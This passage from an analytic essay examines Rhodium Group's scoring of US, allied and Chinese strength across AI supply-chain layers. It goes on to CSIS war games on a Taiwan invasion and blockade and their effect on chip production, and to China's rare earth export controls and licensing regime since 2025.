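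The energy and AI model layers work differently from the others. The energy scores appear to rest on Rhodium's forecast of the electricity available to AI data centres in 2030. The AI model scores combine capability test results with each bloc's share of open-weight downloads. Both sides can score highly on models at the same time because both can do well on the tests.

| Layer | United States | Other G7+ | China |
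|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Connectivity infrastructure | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Connected devices | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Digital applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

### Where the allies are strong and where they have almost nothing

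Allies supply most of the bloc's strength in semiconductors, scoring 2.5 points against 0.7 for the United States. Taiwan's TSMC alone has more than 11 times the capacity for the most advanced chips that Huawei and its manufacturing partner SMIC have for theirs. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung hold about 85 percent of the market for the fast memory that AI chips need. Allies also outscore the United States in devices and in connectivity, which covers telecoms equipment and undersea cables.

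The chip scores understate US strength. Goujon and colleagues say the chip layer includes design, but none of the score's five parts measures it. Nvidia designs its chips in California and TSMC makes them in Taiwan, so they count toward Taiwan's score. An ally can use the 2.5 score to see where the factories are, but not who decides what leaves them, as the Dutch found with ASML.

A rival mapping, Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026), divides the chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, and records where companies are headquartered separately from where production happens. Swiss companies supply nine of the elements, but only one of those nine is produced in Switzerland. Four elements are produced in Vietnam, but Vietnamese companies supply only one. Liu and Turobov write that neither a headquarters nor a production site is enough to establish that the government has control.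 They also found that a third of the elements appear in none of the 117 policy documents they reviewed, so some governments may have bargaining power that they have never listed.

The allies score 0.0 in cloud infrastructure and 0.2 in models. Rhodium adds up cloud capacity and spending by company, so a data centre that Amazon owns in Frankfurt counts as American. A cut-off also takes effect fastest in these two layers. An American cloud provider could disconnect a ministry in an afternoon, whereas an ally that stopped exporting chips or machines would slow American data centres over months or years. The combined score does not show this difference in speed.

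### "Winning"

In the better future, fear of cyberattacks brings the allies together. AI has spread into power grids, hospitals and factories, and the risks have grown too large for any government to handle alone. The United States and its partners stop trying to own the whole AI stack. Each specializes in what it does well and accepts relying on the others for the rest. They open government contracts to one another's companies and stop competing over subsidies.

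The coalition's purpose is to create a market large enough to do without China. Goujon and colleagues expect consumption in China to grow by twice as much as in the United States between 2025 and 2035. They think no single Western country can offer companies the sales they need to cut costs and pay for research, but that a pooled market could. Common security rules keep Chinese suppliers out of the coalition's critical networks, cloud services and devices.

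These rules hurt Chinese firms further up the supply chain. Chinese makers of older chips lose export customers and leave factories partly idle. They order less equipment from Chinese toolmakers, which then have less money for research. China cannot make enough advanced chips for its own needs, let alone for foreign data centres. The compute gap grows until the low prices of Chinese models no longer make up for their weaker performance, and American models become the standard outside China.

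Raw materials need a separate effort. The coalition raises tariffs on the Chinese products it most urgently needs to replace, and agrees on a further tariff that applies automatically if China cuts off critical supplies. New producers outside China get incentives and protection from cheap Chinese competition. Beijing retaliates and progress is uneven, but the retaliation persuades more governments to diversify. Eventually the coalition, now stronger, negotiates with China over trade and the security of AI systems.

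### "Game Over"

In the worse future, Washington still believes that its technology will win on merit and that export controls can halt China's progress. It threatens its own partners with tariffs and technology restrictions until many decide it is unreliable. Rhodium thinks something like this had already begun by August 2026, when Washington's shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 model had strengthened calls for AI that no foreign government could withdraw.

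Middle powers respond by building national systems through local-content rules, requirements to keep data in the country, and public computing projects. These systems are too small to be efficient. Countries duplicate one another's data centres and factories, which then run below capacity. To fund and build these independent systems, governments quietly accept Chinese money, components and engineering.

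China also sells cheap packages that combine 6G mobile networks with cloud services and AI, and the networks bring in Chinese devices, models and apps. China's manufacturing strength makes the devices hard to avoid. Goujon and colleagues cite a Morgan Stanley estimate that Tesla's humanoid robot would cost $46,000 with Chinese parts and $131,000 without them. Beijing uses threats over raw materials to make Washington relax its export controls, and American technology companies encourage this because they hope for sales. Eventually the United States turns inward and largely leaves Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to defend themselves, and several countries speed up nuclear weapons programmes.

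In this future, American developers still have a slight edge in frontier models, but no breakthrough turns it into a lasting lead. China gains its hold over other countries through materials, networks, devices and models that are good enough. This contradicts the claim that control follows from having the best AI, because allies lose control even though the first two of the five steps the claim depends on never happen.

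### The futures in numbers

Rhodium scores every layer in each future. Four of the layers bear most directly on supplies and technical systems. Each cell gives the G7+ score first and China's second.

| Layer | Baseline | "Winning" | "Game Over" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.3 v 3.0 | 1.3 v 2.5 | 0.3 v 3.0 |
| Semiconductors | 3.2 v 0.6 | 3.2 v 0.6 | 2.2 v 1.8 |
| AI models | 2.7 v 2.7 | 3.4 v 1.8 | 2.7 v 3.1 |
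| Connectivity infrastructure | 2.3 v 1.7 | 2.6 v 1.4 | 1.7 v 2.3 |

China leads in raw materials even when the allies win. Its advantage shrinks from 2.7 points to 1.2, but its score of 2.5 still implies more than 60 percent of supply. In the study's appendix of assumptions, the G7+ gains because its members carry out a long-term plan to mine and refine outside China, not because of better AI. Goujon and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency estimate that rare earth mines outside China take about eight years on average to open, so a mine begun in 2027 would open around 2035. An American lead in AI models, however large, would not by itself return control of materials to allied states.

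The "Game Over" scores for materials are identical to today's, even though China "deepens its dominance" in that scenario, according to the appendix. By Rhodium's measure, the allies' position in materials is therefore already as bad as it would be under "Game Over".

In semiconductors, by contrast, "Winning" only preserves the G7+'s present lead over China of 2.6 points, while "Game Over" cuts it to 0.4. In its appendix, Rhodium assumes that under "Game Over" China has 25 percent of capacity for the most advanced chips (up from 7 percent), 55 percent of production of older chips and half of memory. It also puts China level with foreign suppliers in chipmaking equipment and materials, except for advanced lithography. If "level" means half of each market, and the G7+ keeps all of lithography, these shares produce scores of about 2.2 for the G7+ and 1.8 for China, the same as Rhodium's. The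 scores therefore restate the assumptions and cannot count as evidence for them.

The text and the appendix also differ on how far China gets. In the main text, China achieves a breakthrough by 2035 equivalent to extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), which prints the finest circuits, but in the appendix it still lacks EUV and is held back by that. The score fits the appendix. The difference matters to ASML and the Dutch government because EUV is the main thing China cannot get elsewhere.

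In "Game Over", the G7+ score for AI models stays at 2.7 while China's rises to 3.1, as Chinese open models spread to phones, robots and other devices. In "Winning", the G7+ pulls ahead of China by 1.6 points.

Rhodium's baseline connectivity scores don't match its stated method of averaging the component scores. The two sides tie at 2.0 in radio equipment for mobile networks. The G7+ leads by 3.5 to 0.4 in undersea cables and by 2.4 to 1.5 in the equipment that carries traffic between networks. These scores average 2.6 for the G7+ and 1.3 for China, but the published figures are 2.3 and 1.7. Rhodium may have given radio equipment extra weight, though it describes no such weighting. By its stated method, the allies would already have almost exactly the connectivity scores they reach in "Winning".

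Neither future is as one-sided as its name suggests. In "Winning", China remains slightly ahead in devices, by 1.9 to 1.7. In "Game Over", the G7+ remains ahead in chips, cloud (2.6 to 1.4) and applications (2.6 to 1.3). Since nearly all of the bloc's cloud is American, an ally in "Game Over" would depend on China for materials, networks and devices and on an unfriendly Washington for computing, which is worse than switching from one supplier to another.

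### Whether market share measures power

Equal averaging hides the products that matter most. Lithography is one of ten kinds of equipment, and equipment is one of five parts of the chip layer. If the G7+ lost the entire lithography market, its semiconductor score would fall only from 3.2 to 3.1, which is too small a drop for any measure of bargaining power.

The materials score covers only rare earths and battery materials, so it leaves out some small products, such as germanium. China makes about 79 percent of the world's germanium, which is used in the core of optical fibre, and AI data centres need a great deal of fibre. Goujon and colleagues use germanium as an example of how a shortage of a raw material can stop data centre construction, but it doesn't affect their score.

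Rhodium's scores rise in a straight line with market share, which is also doubtful. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, argues that in economic models of coercion, a country's power rises fastest as it approaches control of the entire supply. Buyers with even a small alternative can resist. SUERF's *Geoeconomic pressure*, a policy note on financial power, estimates that a fall from 95 to 85 percent of a market can sometimes reduce power as much as a fall from 85 to 50. On Rhodium's scale, the first fall lowers the score by 0.4 points and the second by 1.4. An IMF article (2026) likewise argues that an alternative financial provider with only 10 percent of the market could protect a medium-sized economy from much of the pressure.

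These estimates come from finance, where a small provider may be able to take on new customers quickly. The effect is probably weaker for minerals, because a refinery with 10 percent of the market can't serve everyone else until someone builds more refineries, but it still changes how to read the "Winning" scores. The appendix says that the loss of market share "eliminates" Beijing's ability to use raw materials as an effective deterrent. A fall from 3.0 to 2.5 looks too small for that. It could be enough if the new suppliers produce the metals that China now refines almost alone, such as dysprosium and terbium, which go into magnets. But the same average fall would leave China with much of its power over magnets if the new suppliers mostly produce battery materials.

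Clayton and colleagues estimate that countries could gain much of the security they want by finding other sources for a few key inputs, without breaking up world trade. A small plant for the metal with the most concentrated supply may do more for an ally than a large one for a metal that several countries already refine.

A country with a large share also needs a legal tool to turn that share into power over others. In raw materials, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, that tool is an export licence, which gives power to a country with a near-monopoly on refining. Open-weight models offer no similar tool. China's score of 2.7 for models depends partly on its 41 percent of downloads in 2025 from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. China can block the next shipment of magnets by refusing a licence, but it can't recall models that people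 have already downloaded. It may gain influence over habits and standards from those downloads, and it could stop releasing new models, but a point in models is still less useful for threatening other countries than a point in materials.

Separate scores also cannot capture how the layers affect one another. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also gives Chinese models a platform to spread. A rise in the American cloud score could therefore bring a rise in China's score for models, even though "winning" implies that the two move in opposite directions.

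### A bloc that may not hold together

Adding Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips to American cloud services makes sense only if the partners can rely on one another. Goujon and colleagues group the G7+ states because they share reasons to align with Washington on supply chains, but concede that harmony within the group "is not today's reality". The chart for "Game Over", the scenario in which the group falls apart, still gives its members one combined score. The American part of that score is of little use to an ally that Washington is threatening.

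Rhodium's separate measure of alignment doesn't solve this. It scores each country from -5, for closest to China, to 5, for closest to the United States. The political half is based on ties such as treaties and group memberships, and counts only the strongest tie to each side. Britain gets the full 5 for its American ties because it belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, and a tariff dispute would not change that. The economic half counts dependence as alignment, so a country too dependent on the United States to disobey it would appear closely aligned. Taiwan, for example, gets a 5 for its exposure to American technology controls because it trades more of the controlled goods than anyone else.

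"Game Over" also assumes that national AI projects end in dependence on China. The economic case that they end in dependence is sound enough, and Clayton and colleagues also find that uncoordinated attempts at independence cause wasteful fragmentation. But so far, these projects have often depended on American companies. Chang (2026), in *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors*, reports a Stanford study of "sovereign" products from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. Buyers gained more control over where their systems ran and which country's law applied, but not over the underlying technology.

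Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* suggests a course that neither future includes. No middle power alone can match American or Chinese AI, but several working together could keep a real choice between the two. They would pool demand, as in "Winning", but without assuming that Washington is a reliable partner.

Rhodium's two futures leave out the most awkward case for allied states, in which the United States is far ahead and coerces them anyway. Both futures tie American strength to cooperation, so readers cannot tell which one protects an ally. If the protection comes from cooperation, a larger American lead without it might leave allies worse off than they are now. The Carnegie Endowment's *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026) has four scenarios, which is at least enough to vary strength and cooperation separately.

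Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026 by two of the same authors, estimates how American policy would change the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese companies. If Washington strikes deals and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through American cloud providers, the ratio peaks at seven to one in 2027. By 2030 it falls to five to one if China struggles to make its own chips, and to three to one if it succeeds. If Washington enforces strict controls, the ratio reaches twelve to one in 2027. By 2030 it is seventeen to one if China struggles and five to one if it succeeds.

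So opposite American policies could lead to the same fivefold gap, depending on China's factories. Rhodium Group thinks an inconsistent mix of the two policies is most likely, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

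## Taiwan and the military route to control of chips

The American lead in compute depends on factories in Taiwan, an island that China claims and has not ruled out taking by force. According to the military version of the claim about AI, the state with better drones, targeting systems and cyber weapons would win a war over Taiwan, or deter its opponents from fighting one, and would then decide who gets the chips. In 2022 SCSP included China's annexation of the island in its description of what losing the technology competition could look like. The argument holds only if AI decides the war and the winner ends up with working factories.

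### Who needs Taiwan's chips

*How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026) puts TSMC's share of the world's most advanced chips at over 90 percent. TSMC has a smaller share of the whole foundry market, in which companies make chips to other firms' designs. It took 69.9 percent of the world's foundry revenue in 2025, up from 64.4 percent in 2024, according to *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (Focus Taiwan, 2026). Samsung came second with about a tenth of TSMC's sales. *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* (Van Gerven) cites 2023 estimates that Taiwan had 68 percent of the world's advanced production capacity and about 46 percent of all foundry capacity.

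Taiwan's 90 percent share matters most for AI, because AI processors are made with the newest manufacturing processes. European companies do much of their AI computing on American clouds, which run largely on Nvidia chips made by TSMC. Europe therefore depends on the US government for access to computing and on Taiwan for the hardware. German and Japanese carmakers mostly need older chips, of which Taiwan makes a smaller but still large share.

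South Korea would also be hurt if TSMC stopped making AI processors, even though Samsung makes advanced chips itself. Those processors are the main use for the fast memory that Samsung and SK Hynix sell, so the memory would have far fewer buyers. ASML has a similar problem, since by van Gerven's figures Taiwan had 80 percent of the capacity that uses its EUV machines.

### Military AI in use and on paper

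Armies already use AI to choose targets, as American planners did with Claude's help in Iran in 2026. Anthropic says the Chinese military uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Segal notes that China has spent a decade on "military-civil fusion", a policy of moving technologies such as AI quickly from companies to the armed forces. Nobody has yet tried these systems in a war between large navies, as a war over Taiwan would be.

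Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the region, has the best-known American plan for defending Taiwan. He wants to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" that would delay China for a month while other forces arrive. The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026), a paper on submarine drones, quotes him and argues that cheap unmanned craft would let the United States build up its forces affordably. Public information suggests that most of the plan has yet to be carried out, but the capabilities it relies on are classified, so outsiders can't tell how many of them exist.

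A lead in AI models might not decide a drone war in the Taiwan Strait. Fielding huge numbers of cheap drones depends primarily on factories, and the software only has to be good enough. In 2022 SCSP ranked China ahead in commercial drones, though slightly behind in AI. If the number of drones decides the fight, China could have the advantage even if it is behind in AI models.

### An invasion, played 24 times

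The most detailed public evidence on how a war might go comes from two sets of war games at CSIS. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes 24 runs of a Chinese landing set in 2026. Each turn covered three and a half days, and most games lasted three to four weeks of game time, according to Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis*. Fixed rules, rather than umpires' opinions, determined the outcome of combat. Some rules were based on history, such as how fast American troops unloaded at Normandy and Okinawa, and others on the known performance of weapons. The team ran the scenario it considered most likely three times, then changed assumptions, for example by having the United States mobilise two weeks late.

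Every game began with a bombardment that destroyed most of Taiwan's navy and air force within hours. In the most likely scenario, the landing failed quickly. Taiwanese troops contained the invaders at the beachhead while American submarines and aircraft, often with Japanese help, crippled the fleet supplying them. Taiwan kept its autonomy in most games.

The United States typically lost two aircraft carriers and 10 to 20 other large surface ships. The aviation site FlightGlobal reported that Mark Cancian put American aircraft losses at 400 or 500 in the most likely scenario, with 90 percent of them on the ground. China's navy was "in shambles" and tens of thousands of its soldiers were prisoners. Taiwan had a damaged economy and no electricity or basic services. Chip buyers would therefore have been little better off after a successful defence than after a defeat, at least for some months.

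Cancian and colleagues found that the defence needed Taiwanese ground forces to hold, American forces to join the fighting quickly, the use of American bases in Japan, and plenty of long-range anti-ship missiles. Their standard rules also treated American, Chinese and Taiwanese forces as equally competent in operations. That was reasonable for a study of ships and missiles, but it leaves out the expected advantage of a lead in military AI, which is the ability to see, decide and coordinate better than the other side.

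### A blockade, played 26 times

*Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025) reports 26 war games about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan in 2028. In 21 games, project staff played out 20 weeks in weekly steps, with each side held to a fixed level of violence. China's levels ranged from coast guard boardings to missile strikes on bases in Japan. The other side's ranged from Taiwanese forces staying in their own waters to American attacks on the Chinese mainland. In the other five games, outside experts, many of them retired senior officers, could escalate or negotiate as they liked. None of the 26 games included players from China.

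The games calculated how many merchant ships Taiwan and the United States could find, how many got through, and how their cargo affected the economy. The last calculation connects the fighting to chip production. Chip factories need little shipping because their materials are light, and aircraft could bring them in and take the finished chips out if flights were still possible. But the factories need electricity, and Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel.

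In the model, chip factories keep their full electricity supply until Taiwan's total falls towards 40 percent of normal, at which point their supply is cut by 44 percent. At 20 percent, they get 8 percent of what they used before, and nearly all production stops. If nothing reached the island, natural gas would run out first and coal by week nine. Electricity would then drop to 24 percent of normal and the chip factories would close. With larger stocks and rationing, Taiwan would still be making half its usual chips in week 12. These results are slightly optimistic because the model includes a nuclear plant that Taiwan shut in May 2025.

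China could achieve much of this result with its coast guard. In a scenario where Taiwan kept its forces in its own waters and the United States stayed out, Chinese crews boarded and seized so many ships that only 13 percent got through, and nobody died. Taiwan's navy and air force could destroy the boarding fleet if the government let them, but they could not cope with Chinese submarines and mines. The study concludes that Taiwan needs American forces once China starts shooting.

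When those forces came, convoys kept the island supplied in most scenarios, but with heavy losses. In the standard version of the widest war, the American side suffered 20,529 casualties and China 13,515. The study estimates that such a war would cost billions of dollars in direct spending and trillions for the world economy. These are only order-of-magnitude figures, given in an aside about whether governments could afford bonuses for merchant crews.

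### The nearest thing to an AI advantage

Cancian lists nine building blocks for the combat model, and none of them is AI. One variation, "Enhanced Chinese Missiles", comes fairly close. In it, Chinese missiles pick out the intended ship in a group 66 percent of the time instead of 33. China can fire 400 missiles at a convoy instead of 200, and its commanders can watch the first part of an attack before choosing how to continue. Better target recognition and faster coordination are much of what military planners hope to get from AI, although doubling the number of missiles is unrelated to software.

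The study tested this variation, along with other changes, in a limited war where both sides fought only in the waters around Taiwan. The comparison below is with the standard version, in which electricity was back to normal by week 13.

| Change | Ships reaching Taiwan | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Enhanced Chinese missiles | About a third fewer | Around 60 percent from week 7 |
| Japan closes its ports and combat bases | 32 percent fewer | Much lower than in the standard version |
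| Taiwan and the United States prepare in advance | 61 percent more | Normal almost throughout |

The better missiles hurt Taiwan about as much as losing Japan's help did, and they halved China's losses. But under the priorities set in the model, 60 percent of normal electricity should still be enough to keep the chip factories running. With these missiles in the widest war, the United States lost nearly 400 more aircraft, while about as many merchant ships arrived as without them.

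Taiwan's power grid mattered more for chips. In one scenario, China bombed the grid while American forces could not strike back at the mainland, and electricity averaged about 10 percent. When the team assumed a hardened grid, the average rose to about 75 percent, with the same ships and aircraft lost. In the standard rules, each ton of bombs removes 8.2 megawatts and engineers restore 1,738 megawatts a week, so China must drop about 212 tons a week to offset repairs. Hardening halves the damage per ton and doubles the repairs, raising that to about 848 tons.

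This suggests that fuel stocks, spare transformers and Japanese harbours could matter more than a moderate lead in military AI. It can't rule out a larger effect from AI, because a model built on past wars will tend to produce results that resemble them.

### Where better AI would and wouldn't help

AI would probably not have its largest effect on finding ships. In the model, China already has more than 200 satellites and a 91 percent chance of identifying, within four hours, a ship near Guam that has switched off its transmitters. Choosing targets faster would help a side only while it still had missiles to fire. In the games, the United States ran short of long-range anti-ship missiles, and China used up its long-range missiles in the widest war.

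Logistics has a similar limit. In recent drills, only 24 percent of America's reserve cargo ships were ready to leave on time, because the ships are old and there are too few sailors. Planning software could make better use of the ships that sail, but Taiwan would still have trouble finding natural gas tankers because few come up for sale.

Submarine drones look more promising for the defence. Fighting alone, Taiwan had lost most of its ability to hunt submarines by the second week, as its ships sank and its munitions ran out. American weapons deliveries made little difference because Taiwan lacked the ships and aircraft to launch them. If they work, cheap unmanned craft could fill some of that gap.

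I think AI is most likely to affect chips through cyberattacks, because the rules measure attacks on the grid in tons of bombs.

An attacker who could shut down power stations through their software could stop the chip factories without firing missiles, and could deny responsibility. Mythos Preview's record of finding weaknesses in well-defended systems makes such an attack plausible. Defenders can use the same tools to find the weaknesses first, so a lead in AI would matter most to the side that held it when the crisis began.

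Both sets of games also assume that Taiwan resists, so they can't test the version of the claim in which AI wins without a fight because Taiwan, or Washington, believes it would lose. In the free-play games, Taiwanese citizens playing for Taiwan refused even to discuss concessions, which is weak evidence against an early surrender.

### Capturing the factories or stopping them

If China seized Taiwan, it would probably not get a working chip industry. Taiwan's factories depend on ASML's machines and on parts, service and chemicals from several allied countries, whose governments could block these exports to an occupied Taiwan. American and allied export controls already prevent China from buying ASML's EUV machines. Engineers might leave or refuse to work. Some production of older chips could continue, but the newest processes would be hard to keep running and even harder to improve.

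Stopping Taiwan's chip factories is much easier than running them, and it would hurt the United States, the leader in AI, more than China. Nvidia relies on TSMC, while Huawei has had to make do with Chinese factories. If Taiwan's output stopped, existing American data centres would keep working, but the supply of new chips that widens the American lead in compute would shrink to what factories elsewhere could make. If China were losing the AI race, it might find stopping Taiwan's output somewhat attractive.

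The blockade would hurt China too. Trade experts told Cancian's team that China turns Taiwanese chips into cars and appliances worth far more than the chips. In the model, China can therefore exempt its own trade with Taiwan from the blockade. With that exemption, China would keep buying chips while other countries went short.

Beijing might prefer to control the chip supply without calling it a blockade. Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, describes a "quarantine" in CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), the transcript of an event on the blockade games. China would present the quarantine as domestic law enforcement and could cite breaches of Chinese law on making or exporting chips. Unlike a blockade, a quarantine is not an act of war, so allies would have a weaker legal case for intervening, and perhaps less will to do so. At the same event, Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities,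 a think tank that favours military restraint, doubted that many countries would see the diversion of ships as a threat to their existence.

One of the free-play games ended, after some 500 casualties, with China and Japan agreeing to escort merchant ships to Taiwan together. The factories would have stayed Taiwanese, but China would have had some control over their fuel supply. Allies might welcome such a deal. Cancian worries that other countries would press Taiwan to give in, hoping to get their chips back sooner.

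### Factories abroad

Chip production is slowly moving out of Taiwan. Van Gerven cites a forecast that Taiwan's share of advanced capacity will fall from 68 percent to 60 percent in 2027, while the American share rises from 12 to 17 percent. TSMC has since committed to five more factories in Arizona and also has projects in Japan and Germany. Haver Analytics argues that this expansion abroad reinforces Taiwan's position, because research, trial production and the know-how for the most advanced processes stay on the island.

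TSMC's growing share of foundry revenue doesn't contradict the forecast, since its revenue includes sales from Arizona. But location matters a good deal to allies, because a factory in Arizona would survive a blockade of Taiwan but is under American jurisdiction. Unless Europe, Japan and South Korea make more chips at home, the move to Arizona will make their supply safer from China and give the US government more control over it.

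### Paying for protection

An ally could also lose control by making economic concessions to a stronger state in return for defense. It might accept worse terms of trade, invest in the protector's factories or agree to buy its technology. This would be an effect of the AI race only if the protector's AI were part of what the ally received in return.

States have exchanged control for protection before. During the Iran-Iraq War in the 1980s, Kuwait asked for 11 of its tankers to fly the American flag. The US Navy then escorted them, and in return the ships came under American law. When the United States gave Ukraine HIMARS rocket launchers in 2022, it reportedly required Ukraine not to fire them at undisputed Russian territory. Both bargains gave the protector a say in something the other state had controlled, though neither involved AI or a concession on trade. AI could make such conditions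 easier to enforce, because a provider can switch off a targeting model that runs on its own servers. Ukraine, by contrast, could have broken its promise with the rockets it already had.

There are two reasons to doubt that the Arizona factories are a concession Taiwan made in return for American protection. The German broadcaster DW describes Taiwan's chip industry as a "silicon shield", meaning that other countries have a reason to defend the island because they need its chips. DW also reports American efforts to bring production home, and each factory that leaves Taiwan gives the United States less reason to defend it. Washington also has a motive for wanting the factories that is unrelated to military AI, because it fears that those in Taiwan could be lost.

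Japan would have more bargaining power. American fighters cannot help defend Taiwan effectively without bases in Japan, and convoys need Japanese ports. Better AI might reduce the need for bases if long-range drones replaced fighters, but convoys would still need the ports. Cancian advises Washington to align its other policies with its competition with China, or its allies may "hang back at the time of need".

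## China's rare earth controls since 2025

China has put heavy pressure on allied states without going to war or leading in AI. Since April 2025, its exporters have needed a licence to sell seven rare earths abroad. Two of these, dysprosium and terbium, are used in neodymium-iron-boron magnets, the strongest permanent magnets, which go into electric cars, wind turbines and weapons. Adding a little of either metal lets the magnets keep their strength at high temperatures. Some foreign manufacturers have stopped production lines for lack of magnets since the controls began.

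### The controls and the pauses

On April 4, 2025, shortly after President Trump announced his "Liberation Day" tariffs, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) added samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium to its list of dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses). The listing also covers their alloys, oxides and magnets. The tariffs affected the timing, but *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains* (Sanderson, 2026), a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, notes that the legal framework was already in place. Exporters need a licence for the listed items, and China has never suspended that requirement.

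On October 9, 2025, MOFCOM greatly expanded its export controls. The law firm Pillsbury lists six announcements, which covered five more rare earths, refining equipment, battery materials, synthetic diamonds and technical know-how. They also restricted the help that Chinese citizens could give to foreign refineries. Announcement 61 extended Chinese export controls to goods made in other countries for the first time.

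Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on October 30, 2025. The United States then suspended a new rule that extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. In exchange, according to Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls*, China suspended the October package from November 7, 2025 to November 10, 2026. MOFCOM extended the suspension to January 10, 2027 the day before it was due to expire, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

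In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to American buyers and tightened its checks on graphite. It separately suspended these limits in November 2025 and has now extended the suspension to January 27, 2027. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) also reports that the ban on dual-use exports to the American military remains in force.

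### One magnet under the 0.1 percent rule

The best-known part of the October package is a licensing threshold in MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025). A company outside China would need a Chinese licence to export certain magnets, and parts containing them, if controlled rare earths from China made up at least 0.1 percent of the item's value. The example below uses invented prices to show how the rule would work.

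1. A German company buys €2 worth of dysprosium metal from China. The Chinese supplier needs a licence under the April rules. It would also have to send a declaration telling the German company that the new rule applies to the metal.
2. The German company makes a magnet and prices it at €40. Only the listed metals count towards the threshold, and neodymium isn't one of them. The dysprosium is 5 percent of the magnet's value, or 50 times the threshold.
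3. A South Korean motor maker orders the magnet. Before shipping it, the German company must apply to MOFCOM. Chambers Global Practice Guides' *International Trade* (2026) says the application would include contracts, technical specifications and certificates about the end user. The German company must also pass a declaration on to the buyer.
4. The Korean company builds the magnet into a €400 motor. The dysprosium is now 0.5 percent of the value, so the company needs its own licence to sell the motor to Canada.
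5. The obligation ends once the €2 of dysprosium is less than 0.1 percent of the product's value, which happens when the product is worth more than €2,000.

MOFCOM would normally refuse a licence if the buyer was a foreign military or a company on its control lists. It would decide case by case on items used to make advanced chips or to do AI research with potential military uses. China could therefore have used its control over magnet supplies to slow a rival's AI development. ASML's machines contain parts that the rule might have covered, and Geopolitechs quotes an unnamed source saying the company was lobbying its Dutch and American allies for alternatives.

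A second clause covers items that companies make abroad with certain refining and magnet-making technologies. In the English translation by Georgetown University's CSET, it applies only if the item also uses Chinese rare earths. Pillsbury reads it as covering anything made with Chinese technology, whatever the source of the metal. On that reading, a company that refined Australian ore with Chinese know-how could need Beijing's permission to export the product. The clause would then cover suppliers that allies are trying to develop.

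China could hardly inspect a shipment from Hamburg to Busan, but it could refuse the German exporter its next batch of dysprosium, which would probably make most companies comply. This is untested because China suspended the threshold three weeks before it was due to take effect on December 1, 2025.

### What a licence application tells Beijing

The licences already in force give Beijing a great deal of information about European customers. The Chinese supplier submits the application, but the European customer has to provide the technical specifications and say who will use the material and for what, according to Zhou (2026) in a briefing for the law firm Taylor Wessing.

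China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) rejected several export applications involving Magnet Applications, a British company, in April 2025 because they did not verify the end user. The company then began sending photographs of magnets in production and information about its customers, and several applications were approved, according to DatamarNews' *China Demands Sensitive Information in Exchange for Rare Earth Exports, Companies Warn*. Asia Society reports that some applicants also had to give chemical compositions and processing methods, which a competitor could use to copy a product. Some forms asked for three years of past production figures and three of projections, according to *German Firms Hand Over Secrets That China Could Use for Leverage*.

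China is using its power to cut off supply (Farrell and Newman's "chokepoint effect") to gather information (their "panopticon effect"). A company that withholds the data risks losing its supply of magnets. Sanderson notes that many Western companies can't see all of their own supply chains, so Beijing may come to know some of their weaknesses better than they do. It could then aim restrictions at the few factories with no other supplier.

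Companies seem to worry more about licensing delays than about disclosing information. In a survey of about 130 members of the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China, reported by Daily Sabah, 40 percent complained that licences were late, while 11 percent said they were concerned about revealing sensitive intellectual property.

### Shortages in Europe and a ban on Japan

China's magnet exports fell sharply in April and May 2025. Car and industrial manufacturers in several regions cut output, and some temporarily stopped production lines. By September, the European Chamber's members had received only 19 of the 141 licences they applied for, according to Table.Media's *Survey* (2025). In a chamber survey published in December, 40 percent of companies said approval took longer than the official 45 days. As Porylo reports in *China Export Controls Concerning*, 40 percent also said the controls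 had added more than two months to deliveries. The European Chamber (2026) found only "marginal improvements" by April 2026.

The chamber represents companies that want faster licences, and members in trouble may be more likely to answer its surveys. China still exported more magnets in 2025 than in 2024. Britain's imports of Chinese magnets fell to 59 tonnes in June, from more than 100 a year earlier, but rose 8 percent over the full year to 973 tonnes. Most of the damage to buyers came from delays, which are hardest on factories that keep few parts in stock.

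Magnet makers outside China lost their Chinese supply of dysprosium oxide, one of their raw materials, when China's exports of it fell to zero in May 2025. Prices for the controlled metals rose steeply outside China and diverged from Chinese prices. Chinese magnet makers can also claim back a 13 percent tax when they export, which in effect makes their materials cheaper than their foreign competitors'. Allied states can therefore still buy Chinese magnets but find it harder to make their own. Sanderson considers this combination the most important result of the April controls.

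FDD's *China Pauses Some Rare Earth Export Curbs While Retaining Levers of Control* (2025) argues that the April system effectively cuts off Western arms makers. German carmakers have had to promise not to use each batch of magnets for military purposes, a promise that a missile maker can't make.

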